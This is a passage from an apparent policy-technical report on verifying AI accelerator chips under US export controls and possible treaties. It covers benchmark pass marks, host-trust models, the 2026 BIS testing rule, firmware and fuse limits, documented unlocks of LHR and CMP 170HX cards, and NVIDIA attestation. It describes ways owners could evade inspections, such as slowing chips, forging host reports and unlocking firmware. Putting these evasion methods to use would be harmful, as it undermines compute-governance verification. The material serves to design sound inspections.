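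An inspector needs two modules to measure link speed. Data copies between them only as fast as the slower module allows, so a single slow result does not show which one is responsible. A server with eight modules has 28 pairs, and testing all of them takes seconds. If the only slow pairs are the seven that include a particular module, that module is the slow one. If the owner has replaced all eight with slower modules, every pair will be slow. A laboratory that receives a single module can test it beside a genuine H100 on the laboratory's own baseboard.

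Low link bandwidth can also have an innocent cause. The H100's 900 GB/s comes from 18 links of 50 GB/s each, and a damaged contact or a wrong setting can disable some of them. A genuine H100 with only eight working links would have 400 GB/s, the same as an H800.

### Setting a pass mark

Genuine chips fall short of their listed rates by varying amounts, so the inspector needs a pass mark based on measurements of genuine chips. These measurements should use the same test program, power limit and type of cooling as the inspection, and should include modules from different production periods.

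A simple choice is to use the score of the slowest chip in the reference group as the pass mark. If the group has n chips and the next genuine chip comes from the same population, the chance that it scores lower is 1 in n + 1. With 30 reference chips, that is about 3%, so an inspector who tests 100 genuine chips should expect about three false alarms.

A statistical model can use the data more efficiently. Suppose a reference group of H100s averages 700 TFLOPS with a standard deviation of 14 (invented figures). If the results follow a normal distribution, a pass mark of 658 TFLOPS, three standard deviations below the average, would fail only 0.135% of genuine chips. Testing 100 genuine chips would still give a 13% chance of at least one false alarm. The real false alarm rate would probably be higher, because the survey of US computing centers found more very slow chips than a normal distribution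 would suggest. In this example, a chip 1.5 times slower than the median would score 467 TFLOPS.

To catch the most likely substitutes, the inspector can set a much lower pass mark. An A100 cannot exceed 312 TFLOPS without a shortcut, and an H20 should not exceed 148. A pass mark of 450 would fail both and still pass the outlier at 467. If the test runs as intended, it should catch close to 100% of these substitutions.

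If two products were closer in speed, catching more of the slower chips would mean failing more genuine ones. For example, a hypothetical cheaper version of the H100 might average 665 TFLOPS, 5% less than the H100, with the same standard deviation. A pass mark of 658 would catch only about 31% of these chips. Raising it to halfway between the two averages would catch 89%, but would also fail about 11% of genuine H100s. Repeating the test on the same chip would not help much, because most of the variation is between chips rather than between runs.

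Monfared and colleagues found timing distributions that looked clearly separate, but left formal thresholds and rates of false positives and false negatives to future work. There are no published error rates, so inspectors will need access to a few dozen genuine modules of each model.

### When a strong chip runs slowly

A chip that passes a test is at least as capable as the test requires, but it may be more capable. A module that scores 700 TFLOPS could be an H100, an H800, an H200, or a B200 that its owner has slowed down.

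A low score is much weaker evidence than a high one, because there are many easy ways to slow a chip. The owner can lower the power limit or fix the clock at a low rate with ordinary management tools. Makers can also build in a restriction, as NVIDIA did with the hash-rate locks on some gaming cards. Another program running in the background can also slow the chip. Monfared and colleagues ran language models on an H100 during their matrix test and found that larger models slowed the test more. They wanted to use this delay to detect hidden work, but an owner could create it deliberately to make a strong chip look weak.

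If a module declared as an H100 scores too low, the inspector should first look for innocent causes by stopping all other programs, checking the power limit and temperature, and repeating the test in another server. A genuine H100 with a badly fitted heat sink will score normally once the technician corrects the fault, but an A100 declared as an H100 will still score too low.

A module declared as an H20 is supposed to have low matrix throughput, so a low score does not rule out a slowed H100. The inspector can still catch an owner who only slows the clock by also measuring ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Reducing an H100's matrix throughput to 148 TFLOPS this way would require a clock of about 0.27 GHz. Its 32-bit throughput would then fall to about 9 TFLOPS, while an H20 should reach roughly 44.

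An inspector could also count the chip's working units by running jobs split into an increasing number of equal pieces, each large enough to fill one unit, and finding the point where the run time doubles. The doubling should happen at the 79th piece on an H20 and the 133rd on an H100. This check also relies on the chip's own behavior, so an owner who can switch off units or slow only the matrix operations could defeat it.

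### Why the inspector should control the host

An accelerator cannot run a test by itself. A host computer, normally the server's main processor, sends it the program and data, starts the work and collects the answer. An owner who controls the host can change the program, report a false time or pass the work to a better chip elsewhere. Monfared and colleagues also point out that a user with full control of the host can reset, forge or suppress the GPU's activity counters.

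They distinguish four situations:

- The owner controls both the host and the GPU's firmware. The inspector can rely only on what the answers and their timing show.
- The test software runs in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the host's processor that the owner is not supposed to be able to alter. The GPU remains untrusted.
- The host and GPU both use a secure mode supplied by the maker, such as NVIDIA's confidential computing.
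- The inspector can trust the host but not the GPU.

An inspection should aim for the last of these options. Researchers have repeatedly broken Intel's and AMD's protected environments, although these would let the owner's server stay as it is. Monfared and colleagues also cite practical attacks on NVIDIA's secure mode and note that the company's security promises exclude advanced physical attacks.

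The safest arrangement is to move the sampled module into a server that the inspector brought. This is easy with a PCIe card, but an SXM module needs a compatible baseboard and strong cooling, so the inspector would probably use a laboratory or a test server kept under seal at the site. If the module can't be moved, the next best choice is to boot the owner's server from the inspector's drive, although the firmware would still be untrusted.

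In either case, the inspector should use their own clock to measure the time from sending the work to receiving a correct answer. The GPU can report how long the calculation took, but that figure passes through its firmware. For a multiplication that takes at least 71 milliseconds, the delay from starting the job and checking a short code is too small to matter. The matrices are over 2 GB each, so the program should create them on the GPU from a short random number or load them before the clock starts.

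Testing a GPU on an inspector's host computer doesn't prevent the owner from altering the GPU's firmware. Altered firmware could slow the chip or give false information about it, but it couldn't make an A100 multiply matrices as fast as an H100.

### The January 2026 testing rule

The case-by-case licence review described earlier depends on tests of this kind. It applies to chips with a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced the review on January 15, 2026, for exports from the United States to China and Macau, and names the H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples.

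Before export, a laboratory has to confirm that the exporter described the chips accurately. In particular, it must confirm that four quantities are "at or below" the values in the licence application:

- TPP
- total memory bandwidth, counting memory both inside and outside the package
- interconnect bandwidth, counting everything that goes in or out of the chip in both directions
- the capacity of the memory inside the package.

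The definition of interconnect bandwidth includes the connection to the host, which NVIDIA's usual link figure leaves out. An H200 has 900 GB/s of NVLink and 128 GB/s of PCIe, so its total should be 1,028 GB/s. A laboratory that measured only NVLink would miss about an eighth of that. Applicants also report peak power, which is not one of the four quantities, and must explain any change to the model's specifications since its launch.

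The laboratory must review every shipment, not just one example of each product, but it can test a representative sample from a batch instead of every chip. The rule doesn't specify a sample size or test method, so two laboratories could both comply and still have very different chances of finding a problem.

The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, test the chips there, and not be controlled by companies from China, Macau or the other countries under a US arms embargo. It may not own a stake in any party to the sale or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. BIS can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses access to the case-by-case review until it finds another qualified laboratory. The exporter appears to choose the laboratory, which gives the laboratory a commercial reason to please the exporter.

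Showing that a chip's TPP is "at or below" a given value requires an upper limit, which speed tests are poorly suited to provide. TPP is based on the peak rate, and measured throughput normally falls short of it. Suppose an exporter declares an H200's TPP of 15,832 for a chip whose true TPP is 22,000, above the legal limit. If the chip reaches 70% of its peak in the laboratory's test, the measured figure is 15,400 and the chip appears to comply, even though nobody deliberately slowed it down.

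A laboratory can avoid this mistake by establishing the number of units, the operations per clock and the maximum clock rate, and calculating the peak from them. It can also compare the results with those of known H200s and investigate chips that score unusually high or low. Memory capacity and bandwidth are easier to judge because their measured values are closer to the listed ones, but the exporter could restrict those too. To set an upper limit, the laboratory needs design information from the maker and some assurance that the buyer cannot remove a restriction.

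When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule, it said the tests would verify the chips' "performance and security". The rule requires the laboratory to confirm "technical capabilities and functions" but does not name any security property to check.

### What has happened since

Few chips have gone through the process. In February 2026, a Commerce Department official told a congressional committee that, as far as he knew, no H200s had been sold to Chinese customers (The Indian Express, *China has not yet received any Nvidia H200 chips, US official says*). By mid-May, the US had licensed about ten Chinese companies to buy them, but no chips had shipped (TechRepublic, *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*, 2026).

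Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, confirmed the first exports of Nvidia's H200 chips to China on July 14. He called them "minimal" in testimony quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) adds that his figure covered Hong Kong as well as mainland China. He also told the committee that the chips had to meet strict national security requirements, including performing to their actual specifications, according to *엔비디아 H200 중국 출하 시작…미 정부 “매우 적은 양”* in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun.

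*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes limited deliveries in August. Each buyer's US licence reportedly allows up to 100,000 chips, but most of them must stay outside the mainland. This matters for later inspections because chips tested for one buyer may end up in several countries.

NVIDIA's licences require H200s to be inspected in the United States before they ship to the customer, according to its quarterly report for the period to July 26, 2026. Importing the chips for inspection incurs a 25% tariff, which NVIDIA has been unable to pass on to buyers. The company has shipped only a fraction of what its licences allow, and these sales made up less than 1% of its $89 billion data-center revenue for the quarter, or less than $890 million. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, that is fewer than 30,000 chips.

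The low numbers are not evidence that the tests are strict. NVIDIA says it has had difficulty selling the licensed chips because of Chinese government restrictions. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three unnamed sources who said Kessler pressed his staff to speed up H200 approvals. Public accounts don't specify which laboratories do the testing, how many chips they sample, or whether any chip has failed.

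## Limits set in firmware, drivers and fuses

A speed test measures what a chip can do on the day of the inspection. If the maker has restricted the chip, the owner may later find a way to lift the restriction, making the chip more capable without changing how it looks. How likely this is depends largely on where the maker put the limit.

### From drivers to missing circuits

The easiest limits to reverse are those in the driver, the software on the host computer that turns a program's requests into commands for the GPU. The server's owner controls its software and can install an older driver or alter the current one. Once someone publishes an altered driver, anyone else can download it.

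A limit in the chip's firmware is harder to remove. The maker signs each firmware version with a secret key, and the chip checks the signature before running it. If an owner edits the firmware to remove the limit, the signature no longer matches and the chip won't run it. However, the maker may mistakenly sign a version without the limit, or the chip may still accept an old version that never had it. A bug can also let an outsider take control of signed firmware while it is running.

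A fuse can set a stronger limit because nobody can restore it once it is blown, but it only records a setting that something else on the chip must enforce. The maker can wire the fuse directly to the circuit that switches a unit off, or have firmware read the fuse at startup and apply the restriction. With the firmware method, anyone who controls the firmware may be able to ignore the fuse. Makers rarely disclose which method they use, and the finished products behave the same either way.

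Missing circuits and parts are the hardest to restore. If a maker cuts wires on the die or leaves a memory stack out of the package, only a well-equipped factory could repair the wires or add the stack. A part missing from the circuit board is easier to replace, since a technician can solder it on. No change of settings can give an A100 the 8-bit floating-point circuits of an H100, because the A100's design doesn't include them.

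An inspector also has to consider how the effort of bypassing a limit grows with the number of chips. An owner with a working way around a firmware limit can apply it to 10,000 chips much like an ordinary software update. Soldering parts onto 10,000 modules, at an hour each, would take ten technicians about six months and leave traces on every board.

### The Lite Hash Rate lock

A firmware limiter is a restriction that firmware or a driver enforces on intact circuits. The best-documented example is the one NVIDIA put on gaming cards. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying these cards in large numbers. They earned coins by repeatedly running a calculation called Ethash, and they rated cards by hash rate, in millions of hashes per second (MH/s).

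NVIDIA announced the limiter on February 18, 2021, a week before the RTX 3060 went on sale, in *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021). The card's driver would detect specific attributes of Ethereum mining and cut the hash rate by around 50%. TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060* quotes Bryan Del Rizzo, a public relations director at NVIDIA, as saying that the limiter did not rely on the driver alone, and that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented anyone from removing it.

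In March, within three weeks of introducing the RTX 3060's hash-rate limiter, NVIDIA gave developers and Windows testers a beta driver that lacked the complete limiter. According to Notebookcheck, the card's hash rate rose from 25 MH/s to between 45 and 50 MH/s. NVIDIA said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it.

Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, explained why this did not undo the mistake. The card checked that its driver carried NVIDIA's signature, and this one did. The driver had no expiry date, and people had already copied it. Every earlier RTX 3060 driver had contained the limiter, so miners had not been able to avoid it by installing an older one. The damage was reduced because the driver was for Windows, while most large mining operations used Linux, and because some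 of the limiter's other checks still worked.

NVIDIA responded by changing the cards, so that RTX 3060s shipped from mid-May 2021 would need a newer driver with a revised limiter. The company did not explain how it enforced this. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that it had blown one or two fuses in the new chips to make them reject older firmware. The newer firmware would then reject older drivers, and the newer driver would apply the limit. If he was right, NVIDIA used fuses only to stop owners from reverting to older versions, and the limit was still in software.

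NVIDIA did not label the revised RTX 3060s differently, so two cards with the same model name could have different locks. Wuebbling announced in May, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, that newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards would also have a reduced hash rate, but that sellers would mark these cards "Lite Hash Rate", or LHR.

### How miners got the speed back

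In August 2021, the developers of the mining program NBMiner released a version that they said recovered about 70% of full speed. *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 30 LHR Series Mining Performance Partially Unlocked* (Mujtaba) reports that it worked with NVIDIA's existing drivers on both Windows and Linux. The program left the limiter on and stayed just under the level that triggered it. If the program went too fast, the limiter sharply reduced the hash rate.

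The mining pool 2Miners measured successive versions on the RTX 3080 Ti, whose full speed it put at 116 MH/s (*How to Fully Unlock Nvidia LHR Graphics Cards with NBMiner*, 2022).

| Software | Hash rate (MH/s) | Share of full speed |
|---|---|---|
| Limiter fully effective | 64 | 55% |
| NBMiner, August 2021 | 77–78 | 67% |
| NBMiner, November 2021 | 83–85 | 72% |
| NBMiner, May 2022 | 115–118 | About 100% |

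Some miners also got around the limiter by mining two currencies at once, since it slowed only one of them. In March 2022, sellers in China offered custom cards that avoided the limiter by using chips made for laptops, according to ForkLog's *Nvidia mining limiter bypassed on GPUs using a utility*. The hacking group Lapsus$ threatened to publish a bypass unless NVIDIA met its terms, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, but it seems never to have published one.

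NiceHash, a mining software company, announced the first full unlock of the limiter on May 7, 2022 (The Block, *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround*, 2022). ForkLog reports that an RTX 3080 Ti went from 80 to nearly 117 MH/s, while PC Gamer puts the earlier speed between 85 and 88 MH/s. Both starting figures are well above the 64 MH/s that 2Miners measured with the limiter fully effective, so they probably describe cards that already had a partial workaround.

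At first, NiceHash's software ran only on Windows and only for Ethash, according to Cibean's *Nvidia's LHR limiter has been bypassed, enabling full mining performance*. It also did not yet work on the RTX 3050 or the 12 GB RTX 3080, which had a newer version of the limiter. Tom's Hardware reports in *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* that the company soon recovered 90% of mining performance on those two cards.

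NVIDIA's limiter cut the mining speed of an RTX 3080 Ti by between a quarter and almost half from the summer of 2021 until May 2022. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022. A temporary limit may have been good enough for a company that wanted to steer cards toward gamers during a shortage, but an arms-control agreement would need a limit to hold for as long as the chips were useful.

### Why detecting one workload is a weak limit

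Ethash has an unusual pattern of work. For each hash, the card reads 64 pieces of 128 bytes, about 8 KB in all, from random places in a table of several gigabytes, and does little arithmetic on them. Memory bandwidth therefore sets the speed. The RTX 3060 has a bandwidth of 360 GB/s, and

360 billion ÷ 8,192 = 44 million hashes per second,

which is close to the 45 to 50 MH/s that the beta driver allowed (miners usually run the memory faster than its rated speed).

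A program that reads random memory locations at full speed for hours should be fairly easy to detect. NVIDIA has not published which attributes its driver looked for, but Smith identified two further checks, one for a slow connection to the host and one for the lack of a monitor. Both were common in mining rigs because miners often attached many cards to one cheap computer.

The limiter's weakness is that the user writes the program it monitors. The memory and processor units are intact, and the limiter slows them only if it detects mining from the program's behavior. Developers of mining software could change their program as often as they liked and see from the hash rate within seconds whether a change had worked. NVIDIA could not make the detection much broader without the risk of slowing games and scientific programs that also read a lot of memory.

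AI training would be harder to detect than Ethash mining because training and inference both consist largely of matrix multiplications, which an owner can reorder or split in many ways. But NVIDIA still uses workload limiters on some export products. Tom's Hardware has reported AI and cryptocurrency limiters on the RTX 5090D, a gaming card for China.

When a maker removes capability from a chip instead of limiting certain workloads, the chip doesn't have to detect which program is running. A GPU with 78 working units has 78 for every program, so an inspector can check it with any suitable program. The choice of program matters with a workload limiter, because the limiter slows only the workloads it detects. A card with the Lite Hash Rate lock, for example, would have run an inspector's matrix multiplication at full speed. An owner who could alter a chip's firmware might also make it recognize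 the inspector's test and slow down only then, so inspectors should vary the test between visits.

### A mining card with an A100's die

NVIDIA also sold a card for miners, the CMP 170HX, which contains the A100's GA100 die. TechPowerUp, a hardware database, lists a release date of September 2021 and a launch price of $4,299. NVIDIA did not want customers to use the card as a cheap A100, so it kept the memory bandwidth that miners needed and cut most other things.

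Hackaday's *Hacking an NVIDIA CMP 170HX Crypto GPU for EM Sim Work* (2024) describes a limit set in fuses rather than in the driver. The fuses slowed, but did not remove, the multiply-add instructions that most numerical programs depend on. The hardware enthusiast niconiconi found a partial workaround, described in *All GB/s without FLOPS*, but the card still performed far below an A100 in general computing. Used cards sold for a tenth of their original price or less.

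*A Canary in the Crypto Mine*, published in June 2026 by Jon Pry of Arizona State University, describes a flaw in the protected firmware of NVIDIA's GPUs. King of Computer Media's *Best-value modded AI card appears! NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining card cracked* (2026) reports that Pry lifted most of the card's limits using software alone. NVIDIA had recorded the card's settings by blowing fuses, but firmware enforced them, so controlling the firmware was enough.

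Someone who rented eight unlocked cards in July posted measurements on NVIDIA's developer forum, in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*. The table combines those measurements with the press accounts.

| Feature | As sold | After unlocking |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit arithmetic | 0.39 TFLOPS | 12.6 TFLOPS |
| 16-bit matrix arithmetic | Roughly a fifteenth as fast | 163 TFLOPS |
| Memory | 8 or 10 GB | Up to 64 or 80 GB |
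| 8-bit integer arithmetic | Restricted | 44 trillion operations per second, still restricted |
| Links between chips | None | None |
| Processor units | 70 | Apparently 70 |

King of Computer Media reports 94 TFLOPS for unlocked 32-bit arithmetic, but the 31-fold increase it claims would give about 12 TFLOPS, which matches the forum's measurement.

The memory figures are less certain. Pry wrote different values to every address of an 80 GB card and read them back, which is good evidence that the memory was physically present. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX Prices Surge Past $1,000* warns that other cards are stable only at lower capacities, often 32 to 40 GB, possibly because NVIDIA had disabled memory that failed its tests. Even so, cards that had recently cost $100 to $200 appeared at $1,200 to $2,000.

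The processor units are the best example of a fused limit that held. TechPowerUp lists 4,480 arithmetic cores for the card, and each unit of a GA100 has 64, so 70 of the die's 128 units are on. At the card's top clock rate of 1.41 GHz, with two operations per core per tick, they can do

4,480 × 2 × 1.41 billion = 12.6 trillion operations per second,

exactly what the unlocked cards achieved. With the A100's 108 units, the figure would be 19.5. The 16-bit result fits too: 70 units have a peak of 202 TFLOPS, and the cards reached about 80% of it. Unlocking therefore seems to have restored the full speed of the units that were on, and left the others off. NVIDIA may have wired those fuses directly to the units, or many of the units may be defective and useless to revive. The figures can't distinguish between the two.

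Pry also found no way to enable the fastest host connection or the memory's error correction, though he did not claim that doing so was impossible. A wider host connection needs parts that NVIDIA left off the circuit board, so software alone cannot provide it.

The card's limits lasted almost five years, far longer than the Lite Hash Rate lock. Anyone who can run the unlocking software can now remove them, and King of Computer Media reports that reinstalling the driver does not restore them. The software works without physically changing the card, so inspection with a microscope or X-ray cannot reveal the unlocking.

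### What is known about the A800, H800 and H20

NVIDIA introduced the A800 in 2022 to replace the A100 in China. A spokesperson told Reuters that the A800 met the US government's test for reduced export control and "cannot be programmed to exceed it" (Euronews, 2022). AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* reports a version of the statement in which the chip's hardware enforces the limit.

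The wording closely follows the rule that NVIDIA had to satisfy. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) created a new control on advanced chips. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) describes it as covering chips that "have or are programmable to have" a total transfer rate of 600 GB/s or more. If customers could have raised the A800's links back to 600 GB/s with a new driver, the chip would still have fallen under the control. NVIDIA therefore had a strong legal reason to put the limit where customers could not change it, so the limit is unlikely to be only in the driver.

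It is unclear from the statement whether the limit is in a fuse, signed firmware or both. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* speculated that the lock was similar to Lite Hash Rate. NVIDIA may simply have disabled four of the A100's 12 links, which would match the A800's bandwidth, but it has not disclosed the design.

NVIDIA has disclosed even less about the H800. It declined to explain exactly how the chip differs from the H100, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China called H800*. That article put the link bandwidth at around 300 GB/s, but the usual figure today is 400 GB/s.

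There seems to be no public statement about where the H20's limits are set. NVIDIA probably used fuses to disable the missing units, as makers normally do. The rest of the throughput cut probably comes from slower matrix arithmetic in the remaining units, which resembles the slowed instructions on the CMP 170HX mining card more than that card's disabled units. People have recovered the mining card's slowed instructions but not its disabled units. If NVIDIA limited the H20 in the same way, the slower arithmetic, which accounts for most of the cut, would be easier to reverse than the disabled units. Only NVIDIA can confirm whether it did.

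AMD's MI308X, with its similar cut in throughput, raises the same question.

### Whether data-center locks are stronger

The limits on the A800 and its successors should be harder to bypass than the mining lock on a 2021 gaming card. They apply to links and arithmetic in general, so an owner cannot get round them by rewriting a program, as the miners did. NVIDIA also had more at stake, because the failure of the mining lock caused it only some embarrassment, whereas it could be in breach of export law if customers could easily remove the A800's limits.

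NVIDIA's GPUs have also gained stronger protection. Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, their hardware has supported confidential computing, a mode that protects a customer's data from whoever runs the server. This mode depends on a secure startup, in which the GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The A800 and the CMP 170HX belong to the previous generation.

Outsiders have struggled to check how good this protection is. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) lists proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) combines experiments with informed speculation where NVIDIA has published nothing. Confidential computing is also meant to keep the server's operator away from a customer's data, and a chip could do that well without protecting a performance limit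 equally well.

Nobody appears to have publicly reported removing the limits on an A800, H800 or H20. This is some evidence that the limits are strong, because thousands of engineers have had access to the chips and Chinese companies badly wanted more computing power. But the evidence is weakened by the fact that a company that had unlocked its H20s would have strong reasons to keep it secret, unlike hobbyists, who publish their successes. The A800's owners also had less to gain, since unlocking the chip would have given them at most 50% more link bandwidth, at the risk of losing NVIDIA's support.

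The CMP 170HX is the main evidence that such limits may not hold. Its limits also combined fuses with signed firmware, and according to King of Computer Media, NVIDIA had described them as permanent. It uses the same die as the A800, so anyone relying on the A800's limit should ask NVIDIA whether the flaw that Pry found affects it. King of Computer Media argues that Pry also casts doubt on the security of the H100 and Blackwell, which relies on similar firmware, but it reports no successful attack on either.

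The limits on the H800 and H20 are probably much harder to remove than the Lite Hash Rate lock was. There is little public evidence on whether a government could remove them with several years of effort.

### Present or recoverable capability

An agreement that caps computing power has to assign each restricted chip a performance figure, based either on what the chip does now or on what it could do if its owner lifted the restrictions. These two figures differ greatly for an H20. The table shows total processing performance (TPP) for a hall of 1,000 H20s.

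| What the owner can restore | 16-bit throughput per chip | TPP of the hall |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 148 TFLOPS | 2.4 million |
| Full matrix speed on 78 units | About 585 TFLOPS | 9.4 million |
| Everything the H100 has | 989.5 TFLOPS | 15.8 million |

The middle row assumes an H100's clock rate. A chip matching that row would need more power under sustained load than the H20's 400 W limit allows, but the limit does not reduce TPP because TPP is a peak rate.

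The 2022 export rule is a precedent for counting capability that can be restored, since it covered chips that were "programmable to have" the forbidden bandwidth. In October 2023, BIS replaced that threshold because chips below it were "still useful for training advanced AI", as Export Compliance Daily quotes the agency. The A800 was a problem because it was too capable even with its limits in place, not because customers had removed them.

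Since TPP ignores links, the question would matter for an H800 only under an agreement that also counted link bandwidth.

Rating every chip at its die's maximum performance would be safe, but it would overstate what honest owners have. Real H20s would use up almost seven times as much of an owner's allowance as their actual performance warrants, and makers would have no reason to sell restricted models. It would also count units that were turned off because they are defective. Even a die's best-known product is not a reliable guide to its maximum. Tom's Hardware's *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market* reports that sellers in China have offered A100 cards with 96 GB of memory and 7,936 cores, which is 124 units instead of the usual 108. Nobody outside NVIDIA seems to know whether these cards are engineering samples or a special order.

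As a compromise, an agreement could treat each limit according to what enforces it. It could accept limits that come from missing circuits, or from fuses that the maker confirms are wired directly to the circuits they disable. It would rate a chip as if any limits enforced by a driver or firmware had been removed. Judging by the CMP 170HX, this would put an H20 in the middle row of the table unless NVIDIA could show that the chip's matrix limit does not depend on firmware. NVIDIA could give inspectors this information in confidence, and an independent laboratory could test the claim by trying to remove the limit from a few chips.

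The same rule would also count some forgotten hardware. An unlocked CMP 170HX peaks at about 202 TFLOPS at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 3,200, more than an H20's 2,368. An inventory that lists such cards as old mining equipment would leave out all of this computing capacity.

Unannounced speed tests can reduce the need for such assumptions. If a module declared as an H20 reaches 400 TFLOPS, its owner has either lifted a limit or declared the wrong chip, and inspectors can report a violation without knowing which. A low reading gives much less assurance, especially if the owner had a lot of warning, because an owner who can lift a limit with software may be able to restore it before the inspectors arrive.

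## Hardware fingerprints and signed identities

A running GPU reports its model name, device number and firmware version within seconds. These details prove little if the owner can alter the firmware or the software that displays them. NVIDIA's newer data-center GPUs can also sign such a report with a secret key, which makes it much harder to fake. Researchers are also testing ways to identify chips by small physical traits that arise in manufacturing.

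### Unsigned reports

On an NVIDIA server, an inspector would normally run nvidia-smi, a program that comes with the driver and lists each GPU's name, number, memory and firmware version. An owner may be able to fake this list without touching the chip, since anyone can write a version of nvidia-smi that lists eight H100s.

Sellers have altered the firmware of old gaming cards so that the cards report the name of a newer model. These fakes were common enough that TechPowerUp added a warning about them to its diagnostic program GPU-Z in 2018. There seem to be no public reports of a data-center accelerator altered in this way. Recent models should be harder to alter because they run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.

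Unsigned details are still worth collecting because they can contradict each other. For example, if a module reports the name H100 but only 108 processor units, the mismatch needs an explanation.

### How a GPU signs a report

In attestation, the chip signs its report with a key from its maker. The key's private half is used to make signatures, and anyone can check them with the public half. A certificate is a signed document that links a public key to a particular device or organization.

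Gu and colleagues reconstructed NVIDIA's process on an H100 by intercepting the messages between the GPU and its driver. It works roughly as follows:

1. During manufacture, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into fuses on the die, where only a security processor on the chip can read it. NVIDIA also issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the GPU receives power, its security processors check NVIDIA's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. On the Hopper and Blackwell generations, the first of these processors completes its own secure startup before the host loads the driver, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*.
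3. The GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of its firmware to create another key, which it uses to sign reports. A change in that firmware therefore changes the signing key.
4. The inspector's software collects a chain of five certificates, two from the GPU and three from the driver. It replaces the top certificate with its own trusted copy, so that a dishonest driver cannot supply a false one. It then checks the signatures along the chain and asks an NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
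5. The software sends the GPU a fresh random number. The GPU includes the number in its report and signs the whole report, so the owner cannot reuse an old one. The report also has 64 records, each with a short code calculated from a piece of firmware or a setting.
6. The software downloads NVIDIA's signed list of expected codes for that driver and firmware version, and compares them with the report.

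NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the results that the checking software returns, including the hardware model, a device identifier, the firmware version, the status of the certificates and whether the random number matched. The results also show whether the GPU's debugging functions are on. An inspector should not accept a report from a GPU in debugging mode, because debugging functions can give outsiders more control over the chip.

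An A100 remarked as an H100 should fail this test because it has no key that NVIDIA has certified as belonging to an H100, and a dummy chip will also fail because it cannot respond.

A genuine chip can also fail attestation. NVIDIA warns that this can happen to Hopper GPUs after a repair that changes how the chip uses its memory channels. The repair alters the measured values, and drivers older than version 550.127.05 do not recognize the new ones. An inspector should therefore install a current driver and repeat the test before treating a mismatch as tampering.

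### Exact product or only the die family?

An inspector needs to know whether a valid signature comes from an H100, an H800 or an H20. NVIDIA's public documents suggest, but do not confirm, that the certificates alone identify only the die family.

One of the five certificates is called the Model Certificate, but it may be less specific than its name suggests. Gu and colleagues link the device's own certificate to startup code built permanently into the chip, and all GH100 dies of one revision probably have the same code. The example in NVIDIA's *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* also names the driver's file of expected values after the GH100 die rather than a product.

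The GPU firmware file has a more specific name, with several groups of numbers before the version. If those numbers identify the board or product, the firmware information in the signed report may be enough to tell an H20 from an H100. NVIDIA would need to confirm what the numbers identify and whether an H100 accepts an H20's firmware. If it does, an owner could install that firmware before the inspection.

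The device identifier is a better way to identify the exact product. Each chip has a unique key, so NVIDIA could keep a table showing which product it made from each die. An H100 declared as an H20 would sign with a key that the table lists as an H100's. The owner could slow the chip, change its markings or alter what nvidia-smi displays without changing that key. Speed tests and imaging struggle to expose this kind of false declaration, so the table would be very valuable to an inspectorate. It is not publicly known whether NVIDIA keeps such a table in usable form or would share it.

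### Whom the inspector has to trust

The inspector has to trust NVIDIA to put the right key in each chip, protect its signing keys and keep accurate records. NVIDIA also runs the services that supply the expected values and report revoked certificates.

Using another company's service may not reduce this dependence on NVIDIA. Intel's service can check a server's processor and GPUs together. It checks the processor's evidence itself but forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA and passes on the result. An inspectorate can run the checking software on its own computers, but it still needs NVIDIA's certificates and expected values.

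Relying on NVIDIA to issue chip identities may be acceptable for US export controls, since NVIDIA is an American company that BIS can regulate. A treaty partner might worry that NVIDIA could issue a false identity at the US government's request. The parties could reduce this risk by having NVIDIA give each of them a list of public keys when it makes the chips, so they could spot any key added later.

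Intel notes that the driver on the owner's server, where the GPU is installed, has to supply the evidence. Tampering with the driver would not let the owner forge the GPU's signature, but it would let them withhold the report or substitute one from another GPU.

Researchers have published attacks that break some attestation schemes, and a chip's owner has years of physical access to it. Ansari (2026) argues in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that hardware for treaty verification should make tampering evident instead of trying to make it impossible, and compares this with the approach of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. For an accelerator, this would mean checking the signature and also looking for signs that someone has opened the package.

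### Rounding differences between models

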